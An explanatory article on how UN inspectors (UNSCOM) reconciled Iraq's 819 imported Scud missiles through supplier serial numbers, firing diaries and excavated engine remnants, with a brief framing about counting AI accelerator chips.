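# How UN inspectors accounted for Iraq's 819 imported Scud missiles, and what the method offers for counting AI chips

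## Iraq's Scud missiles, the 1991 disarmament terms and the secret destruction

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) verified the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles between 1991 and 1999. It had to account for 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. Iraq had fired most of them in two wars before the inspectors arrived, and UNSCOM watched the destruction of 48 more. It was harder to account for another 85, which Iraq said it had destroyed in secret. In October 1997, UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997) that it could account for 817 of the 819.

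The case is also relevant to counting AI accelerators, the data-centre processors built for training and running AI models. These also carry serial numbers, and they come from only a few makers. How much of the method applies to them depends on why it worked for missiles and where it failed.

### The missile and its parts

A Scud is a ballistic missile, which means its engine burns for the first part of the flight and the missile then coasts along an arc to its target. Iraq bought the Scud-B, which runs on liquid propellants and flies about 300 km, not far enough to reach Tehran from Iraq. Iraq was at war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, and from 1987 it rebuilt over half of its Scuds into a longer-range version, the Al Hussein. The new range was some 650 km, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which contains the commission's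 final report on disarmament. To extend the range, Iraq lengthened the tanks to hold more propellant and made the warhead lighter. It kept the Soviet engine, which matters for the count because the engine's numbered parts remained in the rebuilt missiles.

Four parts besides the engine recur in the accounting. The engine has a combustion chamber ending in a nozzle, and a turbo pump that forces propellant into the chamber. The airframe, around and above the engine, consists of the fuel and oxidizer tanks, the engine cover and an instrument compartment. The guidance and control system relies on gyroscopes. The warhead could hold ordinary explosive or a chemical or biological agent, and UNSCOM called chemical and biological warheads "special warheads". The propellant consists of a main fuel, an oxidizer to burn it with and a separate starting fuel. UNSCOM left the starting fuel out of the account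 because Iraq also used it in missiles that it was allowed to keep. The main fuel and the oxidizer were used only in the banned missiles.

From 1987, Iraq also tried to build complete Al Hussein missiles itself. UNSCOM found that home-built and imported items were interchangeable in practically all cases. Either kind of missile could fly from either kind of launcher, and warheads could be swapped too. Counting the imported missiles was therefore not enough to account for all of Iraq's missiles. But inspectors could also check the missiles' parts and supplies against one another. For example, if Iraq had kept oxidizer that only these missiles could use, inspectors had reason to ask which missiles it was for.

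### What the Security Council demanded

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove it out early in 1991. The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms on 3 April 1991 in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq accepted it three days later.

The resolution required Iraq to give up every ballistic missile with a range over 150 km, along with major parts and the plants for repair and production. This covered both the original Scud and the Al Hussein. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all the banned items. The Security Council also ordered the creation of a special commission, the future UNSCOM, to inspect the declared sites and any others the commission designated.

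Iraq had to hand over its chemical and biological weapons to the commission, but it had to destroy its missiles itself, under the commission's supervision. Iraq was therefore entitled to blow up its own missiles, and the objection to the secret destruction that followed was that no supervisor was present.

Once the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this and met parallel demands on nuclear weapons, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end. Iraq therefore had a strong reason to persuade UNSCOM that it held nothing more, whether or not that was true.

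The burden of proof was on Iraq. As UNSCOM described the process, Iraq would disclose its banned items, UNSCOM would verify the disclosure, and the items would then be destroyed under supervision. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse the burden, arguing that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the chance of serious error would then be high. This seems right, because Iraq controlled access to the records, the sites and the people, although Iraq's argument has some appeal because nobody can directly show that something is absent.

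### Forty-eight declared, eighty-five kept back

Iraq's first declaration, on 18 April 1991, listed 53 Scud and Al Hussein missiles, according to a United Nations chronology of the inspections. Iraq refined the figures in May. UNSCOM's first missile inspection began on 30 June, and in early July its inspectors supervised the destruction of 48 operational missiles, 14 conventional warheads and 6 mobile launchers.

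The 48 missiles Iraq declared were a little over a third of its operational force of 133. Straight after resolution 687 was adopted, the government had decided to secretly keep the other 85. They made up 64 per cent of the force, which UNSCOM reported as "two-thirds".

The Security Council did not yet know about the 85 missiles, but it could tell that Iraq's declarations were poor. In resolution 707, of 15 August 1991, it demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" (FFCD), a formal declaration of each weapons programme as a whole. It also demanded immediate access to records and an end to concealment. By the end of 1991, UNSCOM had disposed of the missile weapons Iraq had chosen to declare and had concluded that there were more.

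On 19 March 1992 Iraq declared 89 previously undisclosed ballistic missiles and said that it had unilaterally destroyed most of the newly disclosed weapons and materials in the summer of 1991. Later UNSCOM reports gave the number of secretly destroyed missiles as 85. In October 1996, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), UNSCOM still gave Iraq's date for the destruction as late July 1991, but its final report gives mid-July and October.

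Iraq had blown up the missiles, buried the pieces in the desert and melted down some other equipment. Much of this detail comes from a text written from UNSCOM's side, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) keeps in its Iraq collection. According to the same text, at least three missiles were not destroyed that summer, which would fit the October date.

In April 1996, UNSCOM reported Iraq's explanation for secretly destroying weapons that the Council had ordered destroyed anyway, in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996). Iraq said it had wanted to reduce its banned programmes without revealing how large they had been, because it believed disclosure would complicate matters and prolong the inspections. The explanation makes some sense, since a government that has just filed a false declaration can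 either correct it and admit the lie or try to make it true by destroying the surplus. But a government that meant to keep a few dozen missiles could have given the same explanation.

### The material balance, and how secret destruction breaks it

UNSCOM's main tool for telling the two apart was the material balance. In the April 1996 report the United Nations inspectors described it as a comparison, for each category of weapon, between what Iraq had acquired by import or production and what it had disposed of through use or destruction. Whatever Iraq still held would make up the difference. With invented numbers:

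| | Missiles |
|---|---|
| Acquired | 100 |
| Used or destroyed | 90 |
| Still held | 10 |

The lower two lines add up to the first, so the account balances. If the inspectors could confirm only 88 of the 90 uses and destructions, two missiles would be unaccounted for. This remainder is called the residual, and somebody has to explain it.

If the owner claims that he blew up 30 of the 90 missiles one night with nobody watching, the table looks the same as before. It would also look the same if he had blown up 25 and hidden 5, because he would still report 30 to make the total balance. The arithmetic therefore can't show whether that entry is true. In Iraq's case, UNSCOM had watched the destruction of 48 of 133 missiles and at first had only Iraq's word for the other 85.

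The top line, the number of missiles acquired, can also be wrong. If the owner bought 105 missiles and admits to 100, every later entry can be honest and fully documented while five missiles remain hidden. UNSCOM acknowledged in its final report that its balances accounted for the totals Iraq had declared, and that it had not verified all of those totals. It refused to draw up a balance for biological weapons because it had no firm basis for either side. It had better evidence for the imported missiles because the supplier gave it delivery data and serial numbers.

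Without a witness, inspectors can use documents, the remains of the weapons, or aerial photographs. All three helped in Iraq, although Iraq had interfered with the first two. It had withheld documents for years. At some of the destruction sites, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, it had also "seeded, moved and removed pieces of destroyed weapons", so the location of a fragment might not show where a missile had been destroyed. Aerial photographs were harder to tamper with, and they disproved some of Iraq's dates for the destruction of launchers and warheads. But according to the same text, other parts of Iraq's account had proved correct. Because the account could still be mostly true despite some false details, UNSCOM could neither accept all of it nor reject it entirely.

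On 17 November 1997 Iraq told the Security Council in a letter that "no written and no visual records were kept" of the destruction, because it had not foreseen having to prove it. This excuse is weak, since Resolution 687 had required international supervision since April 1991, three months before the first explosions. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Iraq's earlier accounts. In late 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM an inventory of the missiles it had destroyed unilaterally, which listed the 85 imported ones and seven it had built itself. In 1996 UN inspectors recorded Iraq's position as the milder one that the operations were not *fully* documented.

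These statements may be compatible. An inventory may list what was loaded onto the trucks without recording what happened to it afterwards, and Iraq did say that a separate set of lists, for engine components, covered items loaded onto vehicles for concealment. In that case, there were documents about the missiles but none about their destruction. Inspectors can use a list of items meant for destruction to work out how many remnants to look for, but they need the remnants themselves to confirm that the items were destroyed.

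### August 1995 and the new start

For its first four years, UNSCOM relied a good deal on what Iraq told it. This ended on 8 August 1995, when General Hussein Kamel, the minister who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, left for Jordan. The Iraqi government had maintained that all papers on the banned programmes were gone. After he left, it claimed that he had been hiding information from the inspectors, and it handed over a large collection of documents from a chicken farm.

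UNSCOM learned from the documents that Iraq had misled it very substantially, and it had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Security Council. It blamed its mistake on its habit of taking Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on it looked for physical evidence and original papers, investigated the concealment itself, and sought to verify each event in the secret destruction. It judged that Iraq had released only selected categories of documents and was still withholding others.

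Iraq also had to rewrite its formal disclosures. It filed its first FFCD on missiles in May 1992 and a second in November 1995, which it said was final and would need no substantive corrections. UNSCOM found many deficiencies in the second, and by 27 February 1996 Iraq had submitted a new draft. UNSCOM considered the draft a marked improvement, though its accounting still lacked consistency and evidence. Iraq submitted the third FFCD in July 1996, five years, as UNSCOM pointed out, after the Council had first demanded one. UNSCOM went on to verify this version, with later additions.

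Relations were meanwhile getting worse. In March 1996 Iraqi officials kept inspectors outside five sites, once for more than 17 hours, and in June they refused them entry to several others. The Security Council condemned the refusals and sent Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM, to Baghdad. His report on the visit, *Lettre datée du 24 juin 1996* (Ekéus, 1996), describes four days of talks with Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, who spoke of a crisis of confidence and of Iraq's worries about its sovereignty. On 22 June the two men signed a joint statement in which Iraq promised immediate and unrestricted access to all sites, and UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's legitimate security concerns.

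A joint programme of action accompanied the statement. Iraq agreed to deliver its outstanding disclosures by the end of the month, and Aziz and Ekéus were to meet every two months to review the work. Iraq stood to gain a report from UNSCOM that could allow the oil embargo to be lifted completely, according to the United Nations (1996) account of Ekéus's press briefing three days later.

The programme put the material balance of banned weapons and their major components first, ahead of three other subjects: the secret destruction in its own right, the search for further documents, and how certain people had kept items hidden until August 1995. The burden of proof remained on Iraq, as set by resolution 687, so Iraq alone had to supply the evidence for both sides of the balance.

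## How the supplier's serial numbers fixed the starting total at 819

UNSCOM could check one figure in Iraq's account, the number of missiles imported, against the Soviet Union's sales records. The supplier's data covered the missile deliveries and the serial numbers of engines and other components. UNSCOM called the data "essential" to its account of the imported missiles.

Iraq itself also declared in August 1991 that it had imported 819 Scud-Bs, along with the same number of warheads, 818 tonnes of main fuel and 2,895 tonnes of oxidizer, according to a working document by UNMOVIC (2003), the UN body that replaced UNSCOM. These figures are consistent with one another, at about one tonne of fuel and three and a half tonnes of oxidizer per missile. But they would have been just as consistent if Iraq had hidden fifty missiles and lowered every figure in proportion.

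Iraq's total was correct, although Iraq had not yet told UNSCOM about the 85 missiles it had kept back. A government can admit to everything it bought and then lie about what became of it, as Iraq did with its mobile launchers. Until March 1992 it claimed to have lost several of them in the war with Iran, and then it said it had secretly destroyed them in 1991. Iraq may have given the true number of missiles because it expected Moscow to disclose the sales anyway. No foreign seller had a list of the engines Iraq was building, and according to the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, Iraq concealed until August 1995 that it had produced any.

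UNSCOM's chemical account went wrong because it had no outside check. UNSCOM started from Iraq's own figures for the chemical weapons it had used in the 1980s to calculate how many remained in 1991. In July 1998 inspectors found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, so up to 6,000 more could have remained. Iraq took the document back from the chief inspector and kept it. UNSCOM concluded that the discrepancy invalidated the starting point of its chemical account.

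### Hundreds of missing missiles

In the first years after the Gulf War, officials outside Iraq gave widely different figures for its missiles. The report of the Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the later Iraq war, cites figures from Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the government. The U.S. Department of Defense collected American and other estimates. In November 1991, UNSCOM's spokesman, Johan Molander, gave reporters a figure that appeared in the Los Angeles Times' *300 Iraq Scuds Missing, U.N. Team Reports*. The Federation of American Scientists recorded a later figure from Ekéus.

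| Date | Whose figure | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | Joint Intelligence Committee | up to 600 left, "probably less" |
| November 1991 | UNSCOM's spokesman | 300 of 800 unaccounted for |
| January 1992 | Joint Intelligence Committee | around 100 left |
| 1992 and after | two successive US intelligence directors | "perhaps hundreds" retained, then 100–200 |
| March 1993 | Ekéus | 200 of 800 unaccounted for |
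| Mid-1996 | an Iraqi general who had defected | some 40 retained |

Israeli sources, which the Department of Defense cites without a date, thought that Iraq might have as many as 100.

The first British figure was far too high. UNSCOM later reported that Iraq had 133 operational missiles in April 1991. The Iraq Inquiry quotes an earlier British review, which found that the committee had in effect assumed the worst case in its pre-war assessments of Iraqi missiles without saying so.

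The table mixes missiles that were unaccounted for, meaning inspectors did not know what had happened to them, with missiles that Iraq had retained. In November 1991 the inspectors disagreed about how many of the 300 Iraq still had. Molander spoke of "shades of opinion", and some of his colleagues thought that Iraq could have used the missiles up in tests or launches. UNSCOM's final account largely supports their view. The 300 would have included the 85 secretly destroyed missiles, and Iraq had used up the other 215 or so in war, training and tests. That account rests heavily on Iraqi documents, but nobody has since found the missing hundreds.

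In some of the intelligence estimates, analysts may simply have mistaken unaccounted-for missiles for a hidden stock. According to the Iraq Inquiry, however, the British assessment of January 1992 distinguished the 100 or so missiles that analysts thought Iraq held from as many as 250 Soviet-built Scuds and engine packages that nobody could account for.

UNSCOM also searched for hidden missiles. Iraq's *Factual Report on the Implementation by Iraq of Its Obligations* describes the largest search, in October 1993, after what Iraq called hostile sources had claimed that it still had missiles. A hundred inspectors spent 35 days in the country with ground-penetrating radar and helicopter-mounted sensors. Iraq quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that the team found no evidence contradicting Iraq's information on the issues in question. Iraq wrote the document to argue its case and chose the quotations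 accordingly. Even so, a search this large that found nothing is evidence against a hidden force of hundreds, though it could easily have missed ten.

### What UNSCOM received, and when

UNSCOM reduced the number of missing missiles from hundreds to two by tracing individual missiles, which required their serial numbers. Its final report does not give the date when the supplier provided these numbers, but other documents narrow it down.

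UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) stated without reservation that Iraq had imported 819 Scuds and 11 mobile launchers, starting in 1974. The inspectors complained in it that because Iraq would not or could not produce documents, they had to ask the governments of former suppliers for information, which took a long time. They were still waiting for several answers about Iraq's missile purchases, but most of these concerned technology rather than the delivery of banned items, so UNSCOM may already have had the Soviet delivery data. The total of 819 stayed the same after the upheaval of August 1995.

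UNSCOM must have had the serial numbers by the end of 1996, because Iraq's *Factual Report* says UNSCOM was then asking why the numbers of six Soviet-supplied missiles were missing from all the diaries in which Iraq recorded its missile use. Technical delegations later travelled to Russia to check the numbers on excavated engines with the factory that made them. Iraq says the results cleared it completely.

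UNSCOM could not have asked its question about the six missiles if it had known only the total. Suppose a seller delivered five missiles and the buyer reports firing five. The totals agree, but if the buyer's diary lists the third missile twice and omits the fifth, he may still have the fifth. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can see both the repetition and the omission, and can ask the buyer about the fifth missile.

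### The numbers by year

The Soviet list itself is not public, but an Iraqi counterpart is. The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), the US-led body that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, recovered Iraqi papers that give a serial number and a fate for each of the 819 missiles. The list sorts them by year of delivery:

| Year | Missiles | First number | Last number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 45 | 742504 | 742699 |
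| 1978 | 42 | 784018 | 784180 |
| 1979 | 28 | 794532 | 794636 |
| 1982 | 30 | 827615 | 827708 |
| 1983 | 45 | 838648 | 839073 |
| 1984 | 135 | 841101 | 841998 |
| 1985 | 116 | 853203 | 853689 |
| 1986 | 185 | 863692 | 866698 |
| 1987 | 193 | 876704 | 878891 |
| Total | 819 | | |

More than three-quarters of the missiles are listed under the last four years, when Iraq was at war with Iran. Two of the 1974 missiles are marked "returned", so a seller's records can confirm returns as well as sales.

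The first two digits of each serial number appear to give the year. This may be the year of manufacture rather than delivery, since the ISG dates the deliveries from 1972 to 1988, a wider span than the list covers. Whoever compiled the list could have read the years off the serial numbers. If so, a missile built late in 1987 might have reached Iraq in 1988, but the total would be the same.

The last four digits look like a running count that continues from one year to the next. The last number for 1985 ends in 3689, and the first for 1986 ends in 3692. The last number for 1986 ends in 6698, and the first for 1987 ends in 6704. Between 1983 and 1984 the count drops from 9073 to 1101, presumably because it had passed 9999 and started again.

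A missile's serial number also identifies its engine. The ISG refers to "engine 878426" in its notes, and 878426 is on the list as a missile. This helped UNSCOM a great deal, because the rebuilt missiles kept their Soviet engines, and an engine part with a legible number can survive an explosion that destroys most of the missile.

The serial number 831347, listed among the 1984 missiles, is almost certainly a typing error for 841347. Its first two digits would place it in 1983, but the last four digits of that year's numbers are all 8648 or higher. It is listed between 841342 and 841354, exactly where 841347 would belong.

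If the Soviet list had the correct number, this one wrong digit would produce two discrepancies. The inspectors would find no Iraqi record of missile 841347, which the seller had delivered, and they would find an Iraqi record of missile 831347, which was not on the Soviet list. It would look as if Iraq had hidden one missile and secretly bought another. Such slips are easy to make. In the ISG's published notes, the engine of missile 853667 appears once as 85366. An inspector who finds an unmatched number therefore has to look for similar numbers before suspecting concealment, especially when copying the number from scorched metal.

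### Why the gaps prove nothing

If the serial numbers had run consecutively from 1 to 819, UNSCOM could have identified missing missiles without the seller's help. A missing number in the middle of the series would have meant a missing missile, and only missiles numbered above 819 could have escaped notice.

The real serial numbers have many gaps. The range from the first to the last number for 1984 could cover 898 missiles, but Iraq's list has 135. An inspector who treated every number missing from the list as a hidden missile would have counted 763 for that year alone, nearly as many as Iraq declared for the whole period. In one part of the 1984 list, 22 consecutive entries are spaced exactly three apart, from 841414 to 841477. The factory may have skipped numbers on purpose, or the missiles in between may have gone to the Soviet army and other customers.

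Nobody can tell from Iraq's list why serial number 841415 is missing. The missile may have gone to another country, it may never have existed, or it may have been in an Iraqi bunker. A secret delivery would have left a gap that looked like all the others. An analyst might estimate from the spread of the numbers how many missiles the factory made, but not how many one buyer received. Only the seller's records of which missiles went to Iraq can show whether a gap marks a concealed purchase.

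This means trusting the seller instead of the buyer, and the seller might also keep poor records or want to protect a customer. UNSCOM could partly check the seller's list against the hardware. It watched the destruction of 48 missiles and later dug up the remains of dozens more. If the Soviet list had left out a large share of the deliveries, some of the engines from these missiles should have carried numbers that were not on it. The check was less likely to catch small omissions, and it couldn't cover missiles that Iraq had fired years earlier or hidden well.

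### Reports of a second seller

Even a perfect Soviet list covers only what the Soviet Union sold to Iraq. Another country could have built Scuds and sold them to Iraq under its own numbering, or passed on Soviet-made missiles from its own stock. The serial numbers of those Soviet-made missiles would have fallen in the gaps in the list.

UNSCOM took the possibility seriously because it had received "numerous reports" of Scud imports from other countries. In April 1995 it said that it had found no evidence of such imports and assessed that Iraq had received no additional missiles of this type. It was more cautious in its final report, in January 1999, saying only that it had no evidence to confirm the reports. Iraq's disclosures of August 1995 may explain the change, though UNSCOM does not say so. UNMOVIC kept to the more cautious wording in 2003.

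The lack of evidence for secret missile purchases is still informative, because UNSCOM did catch Iraq buying missile parts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM gathered firm evidence that parts for Scud gyroscopes had been reaching Iraq up to the autumn of 1991, and Iraq admitted this in December 1994. A shipment of advanced missile gyroscopes was intercepted on its way to Iraq in 1995, and UNSCOM identified a supplier and the network behind it. Complete missiles are much harder to ship unnoticed than gyroscopes, and a foreign seller's files or staff might have revealed the sale, so a secret purchase of a hundred Scuds would probably have come to light. UNSCOM could not say the same of five or ten, and the agreement between the Soviet and Iraqi figures at 819 does not help rule out such a purchase.

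## The missiles fired, tested or destroyed under supervision

Knowing that Iraq had imported 819 missiles, UNSCOM had to establish what became of each one. It gave its answer in a table in October 1997, and UNSCOM repeated the table in its final report with a note on the evidence for each line:

| What became of the missiles | Number | Share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent before 1980, for example in training | 8 | 1% | Iraqi documents |
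| Fired in the Iran–Iraq war, 1980–88 | 516 | 63% | Iraqi documents; independent sources confirmed some firings, especially those of early 1988 |
| Used in tests and experiments, 1985–90 | 69 | 8% | Iraqi documents; independent sources confirmed a number of test firings |
| Fired in the Gulf War, January–March 1991 | 93 | 11% | Iraqi documents; independent sources confirmed nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | 6% | Inspectors present |
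| Declared as unilaterally destroyed, July and October 1991 | 85 | 10% | Iraqi documents; engine remnants from 83 missiles |
| Total | 819 | 100% | |

The first four lines add up to 686 missiles, or 84 per cent of the total, and UNSCOM relied chiefly on Iraq's own records for these. Its inspectors witnessed the destruction of another 6 per cent. Iraq blew up the remaining 10 per cent in secret, and UNSCOM later identified engine pieces from all but two of these missiles.

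Excavating those pieces is the best-known part of UNSCOM's work, but it covered only about one missile in ten. It could hardly have covered many more, because Iraq had fired most of its Scuds before any inspector arrived, and UNSCOM had no sites to excavate in Iran, where the missiles fired at Tehran landed.

The 85 missiles matter more than their share of the 819 imports suggests, because they were most of the 133 that Iraq still had in April 1991. But UNSCOM could be sure of the 133 only by subtracting the 686 used missiles from the 819 imported ones. If Iraq had never fired ten of the 686, it would have had 143 missiles left, but UNSCOM would still have searched for the remains of 85, found 83 and not known about the other ten. The physical evidence was therefore only as reliable as the paper account of the missiles that Iraq had already used.

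### The firing diaries

The core of that paper account was a set of diaries in which Iraq had logged its missiles as it used them. According to Iraq's *Factual Report on the Implementation by Iraq of Its Obligations*, inspectors saw the diaries in October 1992, and the entries ran from the missile force's beginnings to the end of 1990. The UNSCOM inspection under way in Iraq that month was numbered UNSCOM-45.

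According to the conclusions Iraq quotes, UNSCOM-45 found no banned weapons and closed many gaps in what UNSCOM knew. The team expected that further analysis might close the remaining gaps and give UNSCOM a practically complete picture of Iraq's past missile programmes, provided that no reliable evidence from other sources refuted what Iraq had told the team. Iraq introduces the passage by claiming that UNSCOM-45 had already reached "a comprehensive and complete picture", which omits the condition. The condition was important because the inspectors had read Iraq's records but had not yet compared them with anyone else's.

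UNSCOM obtained the diaries themselves only sixteen months later. In the meantime, Iraq still claimed that all such papers were gone, according to the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993). If inspectors had read the diaries in 1992, Iraq's claim was false.

Iraq relented in February 1994, when Ekéus visited Baghdad, and agreed to hand over files covering 1977 to December 1990. The files accounted for nearly three-quarters of the missiles, as UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' *Seventh report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994). This share fits the table, where the missiles used before 1980, in the war with Iran, and in tests total 593, or 72 per cent of 819. The files thus covered those missiles and none of the 93 that Iraq fired in 1991.

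Foreign laboratories then examined the diaries. According to Iraq, the laboratories proved them authentic and UNSCOM returned them in late April. In June 1994 UNSCOM reported only that it was conducting an in-depth investigation of the documents, so Iraq is the only source for the laboratories' findings. But UNSCOM continued to use Iraqi documents as its main evidence for these firings, which it would hardly have done if the laboratories had found forgeries.

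An examination of this sort can show, at best, that a document is as old as it should be, but not that whoever kept the diary wrote the truth. The age of an entry still matters a good deal here, because an officer who logged a launch in 1982 had no inspectors to deceive. Iraq had no strong motive to invent old firings until April 1991, when the Security Council ordered it to give up its missiles. To invent them after that, somebody would have had to alter the diaries or write new ones, and make some of the pages pass for fourteen years old.

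### How detailed the records were

The diaries are not public, but an Iraqi document of December 1997 that the Iraq Survey Group recovered gives some idea of Iraq's record-keeping. It lists the papers in which Iraq had recorded the use of its imported warheads. Each missile carries one warhead, so these papers largely describe the same launches as the diaries.

The eight missiles spent before 1980 seem to be six that Iraq used in training and two it returned to the Soviet Union. The papers list six warheads used in October 1977 and two returned in April 1980, and the list of missile serial numbers also shows six used and two returned.

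For the war with Iran, the compilers cite 33 papers, which together cover 516 warheads and vary a lot in quality. The two earliest, both dated November 1980, cover 69 warheads but give no serial numbers. A paper from March 1981 concerns one warhead whose launch had failed and which Iraq meant to use for reverse engineering. Iraq still counted it among the warheads used against Iran, so an item could be recorded as spent while it still existed. Late in the war, a single paper dated 19 May 1988 covers 189 warheads, more than a third of the total.

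The diaries for the missiles were apparently better than this, if UNSCOM was left asking about only six serial numbers, as Iraq says.

The list of serial numbers also has a pattern that fits an honest record. Iraq had used up or returned all 325 missiles delivered from 1974 to 1984 before the Gulf War began. Every missile that it fired in 1991, and every one that it or UNSCOM destroyed afterwards, had been delivered from 1985 to 1987. The list would show this pattern if Iraq's army used its oldest missiles first, but also if the compiler didn't know which missiles had been fired in 1980 and simply marked all the old ones as fired.

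The records of tests are harder to trust. In August 1995 Iraq admitted that it had misrepresented the number and purpose of its missile tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some tests also left little for outsiders to notice. Iraq listed seven missiles as used in engine tests, in which the engine runs on a stand and no missile is launched.

For the 48 missiles destroyed in July 1991, UNSCOM needed no Iraqi records at all. Its inspectors were there and could count.

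### Launches that outsiders could count

Firing a ballistic missile at another country is hard to hide, because the people under attack know roughly when and where it landed, and early-warning satellites can detect the heat of its engine. UNSCOM did not name the independent sources it used to check Iraq's records, but governments with this kind of information were the obvious ones to ask. In 1994 it reported that it was verifying Iraq's figures partly through contacts with governments that held relevant data.

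These observers could count launches, but they couldn't read the serial number of a missile in flight. Even so, Iraq couldn't have hidden a missile by mixing up the serial numbers of real launches. Suppose Iraq hid missile A, and the diary says A was fired at Tehran on a Tuesday. If a missile did hit Tehran that day, it was a different one, B. Iraq's records must then explain B in some other way, perhaps as fired on the Wednesday. If a missile was fired on the Wednesday too, it was a third one, C, which also needs an explanation. However long the chain, it has to end in a launch, test or destruction that never took place. For each missile it kept, Iraq would have had to record one more event than took place, and an independent count of the launches could reveal the surplus.

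The outside evidence was good for two periods. It covered the War of the Cities, from February to April 1988, when Iran and Iraq fired missiles at each other's towns, and the Gulf War, for which independent sources confirmed nearly all of Iraq's firings. UNSCOM needed those sources most for the Gulf War, because the diaries stopped in December 1990 and the only Iraqi papers cited for the warheads fired in that war are two dated 8 June 1991. By then the war had been over for three months and the government had already decided to hide 85 missiles, so whoever wrote the papers could have had a reason to exaggerate the number fired.

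UNSCOM reported that Iraq's figures differed from those of other sources over "a small number of fired missiles" in the Gulf War, but did not say how many. The US Department of Defense put the number of Scuds in Iraq's attacks at approximately 88, about five fewer than the 93 that Iraq declared. The difference is worrying because Iraq could have kept those five missiles instead of firing them.

There are more ordinary explanations. The American figure is approximate, and it covers missiles that Iraq used in attacks. It might leave out a missile that failed on its launcher or broke up soon after launch, although Iraq would rightly have recorded that missile as spent. The failed launch of 1981 shows that Iraq recorded failures this way. These explanations remain guesses, though, because nobody has published a launch-by-launch comparison.

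The team that searched for hidden missiles in October 1993 also spent over two weeks in western Iraq checking Iraq's account of how it had used its Al Husseins in the Gulf War. UNSCOM reported that the team started from known launch positions and searched areas of 20 to 45 square kilometres around them, on the ground and with radar, for places where Iraq had hidden the launchers. The team found no contradictions, which supports Iraq's description of its operations. But this is weaker evidence than a count of launches, because a launch position shows that a crew fired from there, not how many missiles it fired.

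### False entries for past use

Inspectors were most likely to miss a missile that Iraq had recorded as fired years earlier but had kept. If Iraq claimed to have blown up a missile in the desert, they could go to the site and ask for the pieces, but they had no wreckage to look for in Iraq if it claimed to have fired the missile at Iran in 1983.

UNSCOM warned in its final report that in many instances its data "rests on an acceptance of Iraq's basic declarations". For the imported missiles, the warning applies mainly to what Iraq said it had done with them.

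If the 189 warheads in the May 1988 paper were those used in the War of the Cities, the two periods with good outside evidence cover 282 of the 686 missiles. For the remaining 404 or so, about half of all the missiles Iraq imported, UNSCOM had Iraqi records and only scattered confirmation from elsewhere.

Iraq may have overstated its past use of chemical bombs in this way, by 6,526 munitions according to the Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group. This kind of error was less likely with missiles, because Iraq had far fewer of them, each was numbered, and outsiders had a better chance of seeing each one used. But the case shows that UNSCOM could work for seven years from a wrong figure for wartime use.

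Inspectors could have discovered a false missile entry in several ways. An outside count might have fallen short of Iraq's figure for a particular period, or a laboratory might have found that a diary page was too recent for its date. Other Iraqi papers, such as a unit's orders or a depot's stock list, might have contradicted the diaries. Inspectors might also have recovered an engine that Iraq had recorded as fired, which is how an engineer's entry for a test in December 1990 turned out to be wrong. Recovering engines is better for exposing mistakes than fraud, because a government that deliberately hides a missile will try to keep its engine away from inspectors.

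The fuel records would not have exposed an invented launch, because UNSCOM calculated how much propellant Iraq had used from the technical requirements of the launches and engine tests. An invented launch would have added a tonne or so to the calculated fuel consumption, and the missile and fuel accounts would still have agreed.

Outside counts could show that Iraq had launched a missile, but not where the missile came from. In 1990 Iraq made four test flights with engines it had built itself, and it concealed this until 1995. If it had logged those flights under the serial numbers of imported missiles, it could have secretly kept four Scuds without inventing any launches. If Iraq was telling the truth when it said it never completed an operational missile of its own, it could have hidden only a small number of Scuds this way.

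The best evidence against many false entries emerged after the 2003 invasion, when the Iraq Survey Group recovered two Iraqi summaries of the missile account. One, headed "Declaration", matched what Iraq had given the UN. The UN had reportedly never seen the other, headed "Facts". If officials had invented launches to hide missiles, the true figures should have appeared in this second summary. The list of serial numbers supporting it has 516 missiles fired in the war with Iran and 93 in the Gulf War, the same as in UNSCOM's table.

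Officials probably compiled these papers for meetings with UN experts early in 1998, so they may not have been entirely candid in them. But if the launches were invented, the officials would have had little reason to repeat them in a separate account for their own use. The two versions differ on the tests. The list has 65 missiles used in tests instead of 69, one more among those Iraq destroyed in secret, and three that its compilers had to explain separately.

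## Excavating and identifying the secretly destroyed missiles, 1996–97

None of UNSCOM's inspectors had seen Iraq blow up the 85 missiles, and there were no launches that outsiders could have counted, but UNSCOM did have the wreckage. Its inspectors counted the wrecks in the spring of 1992. In November 1996 they began examining the wreckage again, this time to try to establish which missile each engine had come from. This took them nearly a year, with help from laboratories in three countries.

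### The missile graveyards of 1992

Iraq disclosed the secret destruction on 19 March 1992, and a UN team led by Derrick Boothby was inspecting the remains before the end of the month. The team had to check Iraq's claim that it had destroyed 89 operational missiles, three training missiles and 135 warheads, according to *Iraqi Missile Abstracts*, a digest of press reports compiled by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS). The inspectors visited seven "missile graveyards" and confirmed the remains of 86 missiles. Another article in the digest describes pits that inspectors excavated at Dawrah and also puts the number at 86 or more.

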